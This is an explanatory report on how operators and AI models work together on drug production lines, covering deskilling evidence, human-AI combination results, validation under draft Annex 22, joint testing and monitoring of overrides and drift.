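The most widely discussed field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied how examinations done without the software changed after four Polish centres introduced it.

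The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports no such fall in a prospective trial in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of confirmed adenomas, so the detection rates in the table can be compared within each country but not between countries.

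| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Factors other than deskilling could explain the Polish result. The centres performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they could take more patients from their waiting lists. A change in workload or patients could have lowered detection with and without AI, and both rates in the table were below the original 28.4%. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but could not rule out other differences.

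Most of the fall in detection came from two centres, where the rate dropped by 8.4 and 12.1 percentage points. The published counts imply drops of about 1 and 4 points at the other two. The first two centres had started with the highest rates, so their rates may partly have returned to normal after an unusually good period.

The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the matter. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors still includes a fall of about 5 points, almost as large as the one in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also withdrew AI for that whole phase, while the Polish centres switched it on and off by date, which is closer to what an operator faces when a controller occasionally fails.

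*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. AI may also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI assistance later performed better, but they studied only six doctors.

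In a letter published under the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested instead that doctors with reliable AI get less practice at searching and pay more attention to other parts of the examination. This shift is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when AI is absent or misleading. Similarly, a press operator who no longer corrects the fill depth might become better at judging granules. The Polish researchers replied that they had intended only to generate a hypothesis.

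These studies are a reason for a drug company to check its operators' skills, but it can't apply their figures to a tablet press. The doctors still did every examination by hand, whereas operators may go months without controlling the press manually, so their skills could fade more. But much of a doctor's task is finding growths by eye, while a factory can weigh its tablets. The closest equivalent to looking for growths in a drug factory is probably visual inspection.

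### Whether people and AI do better together

Even if operators keep their skills, adding an operator to a good model may not improve decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

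The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. A value of −0.23 means the combination's average was about a quarter of a standard deviation below that of the better of the two.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
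| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

In the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with AI usually did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

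In the meta-analysis, explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference on average, unlike the heatmaps in the Siemens factory. Both findings can be right, because the meta-analysis averaged over many kinds of explanation, and probably few of them were as easy to check as a spot on a picture.

The overall result needs some caution. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combination, because when people and AI are about equally good, the one that scores higher in a small experiment often leads partly by luck.

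In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People working with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. The update covers only generative AI, which the draft Annex 22 excludes from critical uses, and leaves out simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is the better guide to process control.

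These results suggest that having an operator approve each correction to fill depth would probably make control worse, because a controller reacts faster and more consistently. For the end point of granulation, a model trained on 29 batches may be less accurate than an experienced operator, and the two together could be more accurate than either alone. A company can find out which case applies only by measuring how well the operator and the model each perform separately.

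The results also support giving people and AI different parts of a task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. The update found better results where people and AI divided the work, but the division may not be the cause, because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

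### What drug plants have measured

Very little evidence shows how operators on drug production lines perform over months of working with a model. The spacecraft experiment took two days, and the Polish study compared two three-month periods in a different profession. Vaccaro and colleagues state in the update that their estimates do not establish the effect on skill retention.

In *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025) reviewed research on digital twins in plants that make medicines with living cells. A digital twin is a virtual copy of a process that exchanges data with the real one. They found that most of the research concentrates on models, sensors and control and often overlooks the operators. They name the long-term relationship between operators and digital twins as a subject for future research.

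The review describes one project whose developers consulted staff in biopharmaceutical quality control about a model that predicted how long work would take. A laboratory engineer stressed the need to understand and trust the model's results. Production planners found the first version of the screen unintuitive and needed a manual, and the developers improved the screen after testing prototypes with users. This is useful evidence about design, but the staff were planning work rather than controlling a process.

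Deviation records seem a more promising source because every GMP site keeps them. Shahab and colleagues cite a survey by the industry group BioPhorum in which human error accounted for about half of deviations in biopharmaceutical processes. Better automation would not necessarily remove half of them, because "human error" is an investigator's classification and can cover an unclear procedure or a badly designed screen. Bainbridge noted a similar problem with data on designers' errors, where people report some types more readily than others and may disagree about the cause. The records also don't show how many faults operators caught before they became deviations.

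Shahab and colleagues also cite research in which operators who were used to controlling one variable at a time disabled advanced control because they did not understand or trust its actions. In *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, Kluge, Nazir and Manca likewise treat MPC as adding complexity to operators' work. Operators may also turn off automation because a job that consists only of watching is boring, offers no chance to practise and still carries heavy responsibility. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present.

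The usual training, reading procedures, does little to keep operators effective. According to figures that Shahab and colleagues cite, a large biopharmaceutical company spends 3.5 million hours a year on reading and understanding procedures, but staff retain only about 10% of the knowledge. A signature on a procedure is therefore weak evidence that an operator could control the press if the model failed.

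### Remedies, their evidence and their cost

No remedy has strong evidence from a working drug line. The table compares six that a company could try.

| Remedy | Main problem it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the model's answer | Automation bias | Plausible, but little direct evidence from process control | Time for every decision |
| Seeded test cases | Automation bias | A large effect in a small experiment | Preparation, and a risk of distrust |
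| Scheduled manual running | Skill decay and lost awareness | An argument, with no trial on a press | Possibly worse tablets during practice |
| Simulator drills | Skill decay | Small training studies | High for a realistic simulator |
| Rotation | Falling vigilance | Laboratory research on attention | More handovers |
| Feedback on missed errors | Automation bias | Indirect support from simulations | Low where test results already exist |

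If operators record their own judgement before seeing the model's, they cannot simply copy it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest such "cognitive forcing" techniques as a possible solution for future research to test. But Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Recording a judgement first suits a few slow decisions, such as when to stop granulation, but would be a nuisance for frequent ones.

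A seeded test case is an error that staff insert deliberately to see whether an operator notices it. Bahner and colleagues' results suggest including both faults that the model misses and wrong recommendations, since experience with one did not help with the other. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. A company can reduce this risk by telling operators about the exercise in advance and using recorded batches on a training screen, where a wrong answer cannot affect a tablet or enter a batch record.

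To maintain manual skill, Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. For medicine, van de Sande and colleagues similarly recommend periods of routine work or simulation without AI. Fifteen minutes of manual control in an eight-hour shift would cover about 3% of production, or 45,000 tablets on the fast press. A company could instead let operators practise during the start-up tests of the fallback. This would teach them how settings affect the press, but start-up differs from a fault in the middle of a batch.

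Operators can use simulators to practise handling faults that are too rare or dangerous to create on the press. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. Simulators can't include faults that nobody has anticipated, so operators also need practice in diagnosing problems that the procedures don't cover.

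The evidence for such training is encouraging but limited. Shahab and colleagues describe a study in which people learned to calibrate an acidity sensor as well in virtual reality as in real-life training. In another, 40 students and bioscientists reported strong engagement with a simulated penicillin plant, but engagement does not show that they learned to run one. *What should I do now?* describes two short refresher courses in the chemical industry: an emergency simulation for 24 trainees and an on-the-job teamwork game for 45 people. Both showed potential to counteract skill decay. The paper also notes that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping.

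Refresher training need not always be a full drill. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared hands-on practice, testing and mental rehearsal in three simulated process control studies with 240 participants. Testing and mental rehearsal need little or no equipment, so a company could use them between less frequent drills and check whether its operators maintain their performance.

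Research on attention supports changing the person at the screen every half-hour, but if a new operator needs 15 minutes to understand the state of the process, they spend half of each turn catching up. It is better for one operator to alternate between watching the screen and other work on the same press, such as weighing tablets and examining granules. Alarms then have to cover the periods when the operator is away from the screen.

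Feedback is probably the best remedy to try first. In the spacecraft simulation, the share of warned students who overlooked a fault the aid had missed fell from 80% to 22% after they had experienced one such miss. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a period of good performance did. On a tablet line, the laboratory will often discover days later that a recommendation was wrong, but nobody may tell the operator who accepted it. A short weekly review of such cases would take little effort. It should also cover good recommendations that operators rejected, because otherwise operators may learn only to distrust the model. It is not known how long the effect of feedback lasts.

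### The case for removing the person

If people watch badly, trust wrong advice and lose their skills, a company could spend its money on better automatic checks instead of trying to keep operators alert. Bainbridge's analysis partly supports this, because a computer that decides faster and with more information than a person leaves the human monitor with "an impossible task". Human error can also be very expensive. Shahab and colleagues cite the manufacturer Emergent BioSolutions, where it led to the destruction of 15 million vaccine doses.

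A second automatic check may work better than an operator at catching faults the first check misses. Suppose a press has 1,000 weight faults over several years, and an automatic scale catches 95% of them. If an operator catches a fifth of the remaining 50, 40 get through. A second automatic check that catches four-fifths of the 50 would let 10 through, and fatigue would not affect it.

The example assumes that the second check is independent of the first. In practice, the same engineers may design both and overlook the same problem. Shahab and colleagues argue that automated systems still misinterpret data, run with wrong settings and encounter unforeseen anomalies. Removing people can also create new risks, because operators then intervene only after a fault has exceeded what the control system can handle. They may not know whether they are dealing with a malfunction or a cyberattack.

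The answer depends partly on whether a machine can bring the process to a safe state on its own. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. A tablet press usually meets this condition, so the company can remove the operator from fill-depth corrections and let an independent check divert the tablets or stop the press. A granulator is different because wet powder keeps changing after the blade stops, and someone has to decide what to do with it.

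When the press stops, someone still has to find out why. That person needs to know how the powder, settings and sensors affect one another, but doesn't need to approve corrections or take control within seconds. Training can therefore concentrate on diagnosis and safe restarts instead of fast manual control. This makes it cheaper, because it doesn't require a highly realistic simulator.

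## Testing the model and operator together and monitoring them in use

A drug company that adds a model to a production line has to show that the new arrangement works at least as well as the old one. If an operator can accept, change or reject the model's output, the company also has to test the model and operator together. The table gives a sensible order of work and the matching clauses of PIC/S's Annex 22, which was still a consultation draft in November 2026.

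| Step | What the company learns | Clauses in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the present manual process | How often staff make the right decision now | 4.3 |
| Set acceptance criteria | Which results would be good enough | 3.1, 3.2, 4.1 and 4.2 |
| Hold back independent test data | Nothing yet, but later results depend on it | 5 and 6 |
| Test the model | Whether it meets the criteria on new cases | 7 to 9 |
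| Test operators using the model | Whether the two together do better than either alone | None explicitly |
| Monitor both in production | Whether the test results still apply | 3.3 and 10 |

### How well people do the job now

Published measurements of press operators' decisions are scarce. Manual inspection of injectable medicines is better studied. Inspectors hold each container against a black and a white background and look for particles, cracks and other defects. Their reliability is described by sensitivity, the share of defective units they reject, and specificity, the share of good units they accept.

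Sadeghipour and Bugmann (2007), in *The reliability of operators when visually inspecting parenteral drugs*, tested 11 staff at a hospital pharmacy in Geneva. Each inspected sets of 100 vials, 10 of which contained particles of 100 to 500 micrometres. Passing a test meant finding at least 80% of the contaminated vials in a set. Four people passed both of their tests, two passed one and five failed both. The paper also reports results for five expert inspectors from a drug company, who each checked the same 250 syringes ten times.

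| | Hospital staff | Company experts |
|---|---|---|
| Defective units in the test set | 10 of 100 | 80 of 250 |
| Average sensitivity | 65% | 62% |
| Lowest and highest sensitivity | 30% and 100% | 56% and 66% |
| Average specificity | 93% | 89.5% |

The experts were more consistent with one another, but they still missed more than a third of the defects. Sadeghipour and Bugmann also considered the experts more reliable at detecting defective units, because 74% of the units they rejected were defective, compared with 56% for the hospital staff. This comparison is misleading because almost a third of the syringes the experts inspected were defective. If only 10% had been defective, about 40% of the experts' rejections would have been correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

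The size of the particles matters just as much. According to a Pfizer manager quoted in Fierce Pharma's *Particle detection pits man against machine*, an inspector has almost no chance of seeing a 50-micrometre particle in a small vial of clear liquid, about a 40% chance at 100 micrometres and over 95% at 200. The same inspector could therefore score 40% or 95% depending on the particle sizes in the test set. A company has to test its own staff on the cases it will later give to the model, rather than take 62% from the literature as its baseline.

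Baselines can also overstate how well operators perform. In *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy*, Jambon, Forat and colleagues (2024) report that three technicians made no mistakes in 96 inspections of 16 vials, using a magnifying lens and rollers for half of the inspections. But, like a model tested on its training data, the technicians had trained on the same collection of vials and may have remembered some of them.

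van den Born-Bondt, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Development of an Adaptable Qualification Test Set for Personnel*, describe how to make a better set. Between 10% and 20% of the units should be defective, the containers should match those in production, and the defects should cover the range that inspectors normally meet. The researchers made their own defects from materials such as talc, glass splinters and cloth fibres, and numbered the vials in ink that shows only under ultraviolet light. Inspectors typically requalify at least once a year.

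The test should also match normal working conditions. If inspectors normally work for 30 minutes between breaks, the test should last 30 minutes and include the usual number of units, according to ECA's *Questions & Answers on Manual Visual Inspection (MVI)*. Inspectors can score well on sensitivity by rejecting everything doubtful. One person in Geneva found all ten contaminated vials but also rejected 17 good ones. For this reason, GMP Navigator's *Visual Inspection Guide* (2025) includes a false-reject rate when qualifying inspectors.

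Das (2020), in *Evaluation of Visual Inspection in Parenteral Products*, recommends having several inspectors examine the same units on three different days. In the article's worked scenario, three inspectors misjudged the same good vial in eight of nine attempts, which suggests it was borderline. Das prefers to replace such a vial with a more obviously good one. This makes the inspectors' scores easier to interpret, but production also contains borderline vials, so removing them all sets the baseline too high.

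For an advisory model on a tablet line, the equivalent baseline might be how often operators correctly predict that a batch will be too soft, or how often the granules have the right moisture when the operator decides when to stop drying. The company has to collect these results before operators see the model, because afterwards it can no longer measure how they worked without the model.

### Acceptance criteria that a model can fail

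Clause 4.3 of the draft, headed "No decrease", requires a model to meet at least the standard of the process it replaces, so a company cannot accept a model merely because 90% sounds high.

The rule is still only a minimum. If inspectors find 62% of defects, a model that finds 63% would meet the rule on that measure while missing 37 defects in every 100. The rule also doesn't settle what to do when a model is better on one measure and worse on another. A model that finds 75% of defects but rejects 15% of good units would have higher sensitivity than the company experts in the Geneva paper but lower specificity. An expert in the process has to define the criteria, and the company has to approve them before testing, so nobody can choose the more favourable measure afterwards.

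Overall accuracy is a poor criterion because good units usually outnumber bad ones. In Das's scenario, each inspector makes 300 inspections, 60 of them of defective vials, and needs 95% accuracy. An inspector who accepts every good vial could miss a quarter of the defective ones (15 of 60) and still reach 95%. Das therefore also calculates errors on good and defective vials separately.

Defects also differ in seriousness. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* describes the usual division into critical, major and minor defects, each with its own limit. Under the draft, a company may also set separate criteria for subgroups such as sites, machines, materials or types of defect. Averages across subgroups can mislead. Jambon and colleagues' automated inspection machine detected every glass particle and stopper fragment in 50-millilitre vials and none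 in 10-millilitre vials, so an average across both sizes would overstate how well it detects these defects in the smaller vials.

A test needs enough cases to show "no decrease". Suppose inspectors find 80% of defects, and the model finds 84 of 100. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 91%, so the model could be worse than the inspectors. If it finds 90 of 100, the interval runs from 82% to 95%, which is above the inspectors' 80%. However, if only 20 of the 100 defects were cracks and the model found 18 of them, the interval for cracks is wider, from 68% to 99%. Each important subgroup therefore needs enough cases, as clause 5.2 requires.

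### Keeping the test data independent

Clauses 5 to 7 of the draft are meant to ensure that a model's score reflects how it handles new cases. The test data should cover common and rare variations, and the company should verify that they are labelled correctly, for example with several independent experts or a laboratory test. It can collect the test data after training or split them off beforehand. If it splits them off, the people who develop the model should never have had access to them.

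The company should also record how often it has used each test set. Suppose a poor model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If developers try seven equally poor versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 52%. Without a record of every attempt, the final report would show only a successful test.

In *Artificial Intelligence-Based Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Tablets*, Mahmood, Rehman and colleagues (2026) collected 640 photographs of at most 550 tablets, so some tablets appear more than once. A random split could have put pictures of the same tablet in both the training and test data, leaking information from one to the other. The researchers instead kept all pictures of a tablet in the same group and photographed the training, validation and test groups about two weeks apart. A second pharmacist labelled each picture without knowing the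 first pharmacist's answer.

The scores in this careful test were lower than many of the accuracy figures for tablet models. The best of 12 models had an F1 score of 88.6%. F1 combines the share of defects found with the share of rejections that are correct. With 200 test pictures, the researchers could not statistically distinguish this model from those that scored 87.1% and 85.7%. They then tried all 12, without retraining, on pictures of a different product from another dataset. The ranking changed, and two vision transformers, a newer type of model, did worse than on the original test.

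Pharmacists had deliberately damaged 55 of the 100 defective tablets in the test set. A company whose test set also combines real and artificial defects should report the results for each separately, in case the model mainly detects marks left by the pharmacists' tools.

The system that Gams and colleagues built from 29 batches would have had difficulty meeting these clauses. Its test cases were slightly altered copies of real batches, and the draft advises against using generated test data without full justification. The experts had also edited its rules after seeing every batch. A small site may be unable to find experts who have never seen the test data, so the draft allows an expert who has seen them to work on the model alongside a colleague who has not. A cleaner solution for a tablet line is to freeze the model and test it on later batches, including some made from new deliveries of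 powder.

Before the test, the company approves a plan that specifies the criteria, data and calculations. It then has to explain any departure from the plan, including any test data it left out. Otherwise it could exclude a difficult batch as an "outlier", although difficult batches are where an operator most needs good advice.

### Why two good inspectors can make a worse pair

Suppose a model catches 90 of 100 defects and an inspector working alone catches 80. If the inspector checks every unit without seeing the model's answer, and their errors are independent, the inspector should find eight of the ten defects that the model missed. The company would then catch 98 defects by rejecting every unit that either one flagged.

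Now suppose the inspector sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. They trust the model when it passes a unit and find only one of its ten misses. They also wrongly clear 5% of its correct flags, or 4.5 defects on average. The pair catches 90 − 4.5 + 1 = 86.5, or about 86 defects, fewer than the model alone. In general:

share caught by the pair = S × (1 − c) + (1 − S) × m

*S* is the share of defects that the model catches, *c* the share of its correct flags that the inspector clears, and *m* the share of its misses that the inspector finds. Review increases detection only if *m* is more than *S* / (1 − *S*) times *c*. For a model that catches 90% of defects, the ratio is 9, so an inspector who clears 5% of correct flags has to find more than 45% of the misses. For a model that catches 99%, the ratio is 99. An inspector who can clear the model's flags therefore finds it harder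 to improve detection as the model gets better.

A company can avoid part of this loss by letting the inspector add flags freely but requiring a second measurement to remove one. In the example, *c* then falls to almost zero and the pair catches about 91. This rule adds work and may waste more product, because good units that the model wrongly flagged also need the second measurement.

Even the estimate of 98 is optimistic, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) used a model that identifies pills from photographs. In 93% of its mistakes, the model confused two medicines with the same colour and shape, which a person could easily confuse too. If five of the ten missed defects in the example were too small for anyone to see, the inspector would find about four of the other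 five, and two fully separate checks would catch 94 defects rather than 98.

### Measuring the pair

In a study by Senoner and colleagues, electronics workers who saw only the model's score missed more defects than the model alone. Of those who also saw heatmaps, 73.1% had higher balanced accuracy than the model. The rest did not, so a joint test of model and operator should report individual results as well as the average.

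*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on dispensing, which is a closer match to medicine production. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures and accepted or rejected each bottle. They checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI. Half of them saw only the AI's result for whether features such as the colour and imprint matched. The others also saw a chart of the probabilities behind that result.

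The researchers report results separately for right and wrong advice. Weighting these by the number of cases of each kind gives the performance of the pair:

| | Wrong medicines rejected | Right medicines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists alone | 81.2% | 94.6% |
| AI alone, on the test cases | 91.7% | 78.9% |
| Pharmacists with AI, no probabilities | 90.5% | 95.4% |
| Pharmacists with AI and probabilities | 95.0% | 92.4% |

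Pharmacists with either kind of AI rejected more wrong medicines than pharmacists alone. But when the AI didn't show probabilities, they rejected slightly fewer than the AI would have alone. They helped by accepting right medicines that the AI had rejected. When the AI showed probabilities, they caught more wrong medicines but also rejected more right ones.

The evidence is weak for the most dangerous case, in which the AI approves a wrong medicine. Pharmacists caught the mistake 83.3% of the time with probabilities and 76.7% without, but each person saw only two such cases, so the difference is between 25 and 23 correct decisions out of 30. The comparison with unaided pharmacists is also uncertain, because Lester and colleagues used different pictures for the tests with and without the AI.

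The numbers are this small because good models rarely make mistakes. The AI was right 98.46% of the time on its usual data, so the researchers added cases it had got wrong until its accuracy fell to 79%. Kim and colleagues did the same and included five wrongly approved medicines in every 100 cases. A company can use this method to estimate *m* and *c*, then put them into the formula with the model's normal sensitivity.

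However, extra errors change people's behaviour. Someone who sees the AI fail in a fifth of cases has reason to check it carefully, but on a normal line the same person might see no failure for weeks. The *m* from such a test is therefore probably too high. The company can check this later by using seeded test cases to see whether operators find fewer errors than they did in the original test.

The test should also use the screen that operators will have in production. Kim and colleagues compared showing pharmacists an AI's advice before they decided with showing it only if the AI disagreed with their decision. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting the right medicine, trust fell by about two points more on a 100-point scale if the advice came after the pharmacist had accepted the medicine than if it came before. The paper reports trust rather than accuracy, so it does not show which arrangement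 catches more mistakes.

For a tablet line, a practical joint test has three parts. Operators judge recorded cases without the model, the model judges the same cases, and operators judge a matched set with the model. Half of the operators start with each set, which prevents an easier set from favouring one method. No participant knows the laboratory results. If the pair in the earlier example missed about five defects that the model alone caught, and caught one that it missed, in a test with 100 defects, the difference could easily be luck. In a test with 500 defects, missing 23 and gaining 5 in this way would happen only about once in 1,000 tests if review made no difference.

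The company can use recorded cases to test questions with a known answer, such as whether the tablets from a past batch were too soft. Recorded cases cannot show what would have happened at a setting that nobody used, so the company needs real runs to test recommended settings, for instance with paired containers of the same granules.

### Testing the model less and reviewing it more

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 of the draft apply when a model gives input to a human decision and the company has reduced its testing of the model. The description of the model's intended use should then include the operator's responsibility. The company should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process", keep records and, in some cases, have staff review or test every output.

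Bhandari, writing in Pharmaceutical Online, calls this a trade-off and considers monitoring the person the harder part, because most teams have more practice testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently.

Replacing some of a model's testing with human review can leave more errors if reviewers only look at the output. Suppose full testing would have reduced a model's error rate from 10% to 2%. If the company skips that work and relies on a reviewer who catches 62% of errors, as the experts inspecting syringes did, 3.8% of the outputs are still wrong. The reviewer would have to catch more than 80% of errors to do better than the fully tested model without review. With less testing, the company also knows less about where the model fails, so it can't tell reviewers what to look for or include those failures in their training.

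Operator review is a better substitute for evidence of a low error rate when it includes an independent measurement. An operator who receives a recommendation to stop drying can measure the moisture in a sample of granules before following it. This happens a few times per batch, so it adds little work, and a wrong prediction does little harm because the measurement can catch it. This kind of review may also be the only way to start using a model at a site with few batches, where showing a low error rate can take years. Each measured batch adds to the evidence, and the company can reduce the review once there is enough.

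A model that adjusts fill depth every few seconds leaves no time for such a measurement before each action. Less testing is also hard to justify when each output looks reasonable by itself and the error appears only in a pattern across outputs, as with the deviation classifier that Bhandari describes.

The draft requires a company to monitor the operator only where it has reduced the testing of the model. Yet an operator and a fully tested model can together catch only 86 of 100 defects even when the model alone catches 90, and the draft would not explicitly require anyone to measure this. ECA's *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?* leaves the condition about reduced testing out of its summary, so it appears to require monitoring of operators wherever a model informs a human decision. The summary is inaccurate, but monitoring operators in all such cases would be better practice.

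### The packaging site

Tests run before a model is put into use may not reflect how it performs later. In Bhandari's case, the deviation classifier was trained on data from a sterile site and under-rated the risk of events at a packaging site, which the company noticed only after comparing several months of results. The tool searched for familiar words such as "sterile" and, when it did not find them, rated deviations as low or at most medium risk, including some that should have been rated high.

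Reading any single report carefully would not have revealed the pattern, but counting high-risk classifications could have raised suspicion early. If 15% of deviations at other sites are high risk, the chance that a similar site has none in 20 consecutive deviations is about 4%, and the chance of none in 40 is 0.15%. A packaging site may have fewer serious deviations, so the count would not prove a fault, but it would give the quality team a reason to have someone classify a sample without seeing the tool's answers.

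The site was not in the training data, which also gave the company a warning before the first classification. The draft's requirement to divide the inputs into subgroups, including geographical sites, could have exposed the gap before use. The company later tightened its change control to require a formal change and an assessment for any use at a site not included in the training data. Pharmaceutical Online does not report the number of deviations or misclassifications, so the size of the error is unknown.

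### Watching inputs and results

Clause 10.4 of the draft asks companies to check regularly whether the input data still resemble the data they tested the model on, and to define measures of drift. Checking that each value is within its usual range is not enough. Suppose granule moisture averaged 2.0% in the test batches, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. If the next 16 batches average 2.2%, every one of them may be within the old range, but a shift this large in the average would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Dry granules and a low compression force may also each have appeared in the test data, but never together.

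Drift in the inputs does not always make predictions worse. Predictions can also get worse without drift, for example if a new lubricant changes how the granules bond while moisture and particle size stay the same. Clause 10.3 therefore also calls for regular monitoring of the model's performance, using the same measures as in the test. One of its examples is a change in lighting, which can affect a camera system even when the product is unchanged.

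Performance is harder to monitor than inputs because the company needs to know the right answer. If the laboratory tests only units that the model has flagged, it can count false alarms but cannot discover what the model missed. *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects* describes a precedent from injectable medicines, where staff often reinspect a random sample of the accepted containers after inspectors have checked every one.

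The sample has to be large to reveal rare errors. If 0.2% of accepted units are defective, a sample of 200 contains no defective units about two-thirds of the time. A sample needs about 1,500 units to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A company may have to combine samples from several batches, which delays the warning but costs less than testing 1,500 units from each.

When an operator rejects a recommendation to lower the compression force, nobody sees the tablets that setting would have produced. The results of accepted recommendations may look good because operators have rejected the worst ones. If less experienced operators took over, results could get worse even though the model had not changed. Staff should therefore assess the model's predictions separately from its recommendations, by comparing the predicted tablet hardness with the hardness measured at the setting actually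 used.

### When no overrides are a warning

The number of overrides is easy to collect and available immediately. A control chart shows whether a week's number is unusual. If operators normally override a share *p* of *n* recommendations, the usual limits are three standard deviations from the average:

limits = p ± 3 × √[p × (1 − p) / n]

If operators normally override 5% of 200 weekly recommendations, one standard deviation is about 1.54 percentage points. The limits, set three standard deviations either side of 5%, are therefore about 0.4% and 9.6%. An ordinary week has about 10 overrides, and a week with none or with 20 or more would fall outside the limits.

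A high override rate might mean that the powder has changed, a sensor is faulty or a new operator distrusts the model. Staff should also investigate a week without overrides, because at the normal rate this would happen only about once in 28,500 weeks. The model may have improved, but operators may also have stopped checking, a new form may have made overriding the model too much trouble, or the computer may have stopped recording overrides. Staff can tell these explanations apart by checking how long operators took to decide, whether they opened the supporting measurements, and how they respond to a known error on a training screen.

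The chart is slow to detect a gradual loss of attention. If the override rate falls from 5% to 2%, a week with no overrides occurs only about once in 57 weeks. A second rule can help by triggering an investigation when weekly overrides stay below 10 for eight weeks in a row. At the normal 5% rate, this happens in about 0.2% of eight-week periods, but at 2% it is very likely.

The limits also assume that overrides are independent. On a tablet line, one difficult batch can cause 15 overrides in one shift, so the real variation may be greater than the formula gives. In that case, the company can count the batches with at least one override or calculate the limits from its own history. It needs to monitor individual operators over longer periods, because someone who receives 50 recommendations in a week has an 8% chance of overriding none of them at the normal rate. One week without overrides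 is therefore no reason for a supervisor to confront an operator.

Operators could reject a steady 5% of recommendations and still be rejecting the wrong ones. Comparing perhaps 20 overrides and 20 accepted recommendations with laboratory results each month would show whether operators are still catching errors. It would also give them the feedback that made the students in the spacecraft simulation more alert.

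### Which tests to repeat after a change

The draft puts the model, its computer system and the whole process it assists under change control. Clause 10.1 therefore requires that a retest be considered when any of these changes, including physical objects that the model uses as input. Clause 10.2 adds technical protection against unauthorised changes. For example, a computer can check the model file against a stored fingerprint before each batch and not start if they differ.

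Romero-Obon and colleagues likewise include retraining and use in a new setting among the changes that need an impact assessment and approval. The table shows which earlier results a change might invalidate on a tablet line.

| Change | What may no longer be true | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A retrained model | Its accuracy and the kinds of mistake it makes | The model test on unused data, then the joint test with its new mistakes |
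| A new powder supplier | The test data resemble current material | The input comparison and a model test on the new powder |
| A new moisture sensor | The same reading means the same moisture | A period with both sensors in place |
| A redesigned screen | Operators respond to the advice as before | The joint test |
| Less time for each review | Operators catch as many errors as before | The joint test at the new pace |

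The last two changes are easy to overlook because the model stays the same. In the experiment by Lester and colleagues, both groups of pharmacists had the same model and pictures, but the group that also saw a probability chart rejected more wrong medicines and more correct ones. A software update that adds or removes such a chart can therefore change operators' decisions on a production line even if the model's predictions stay the same.
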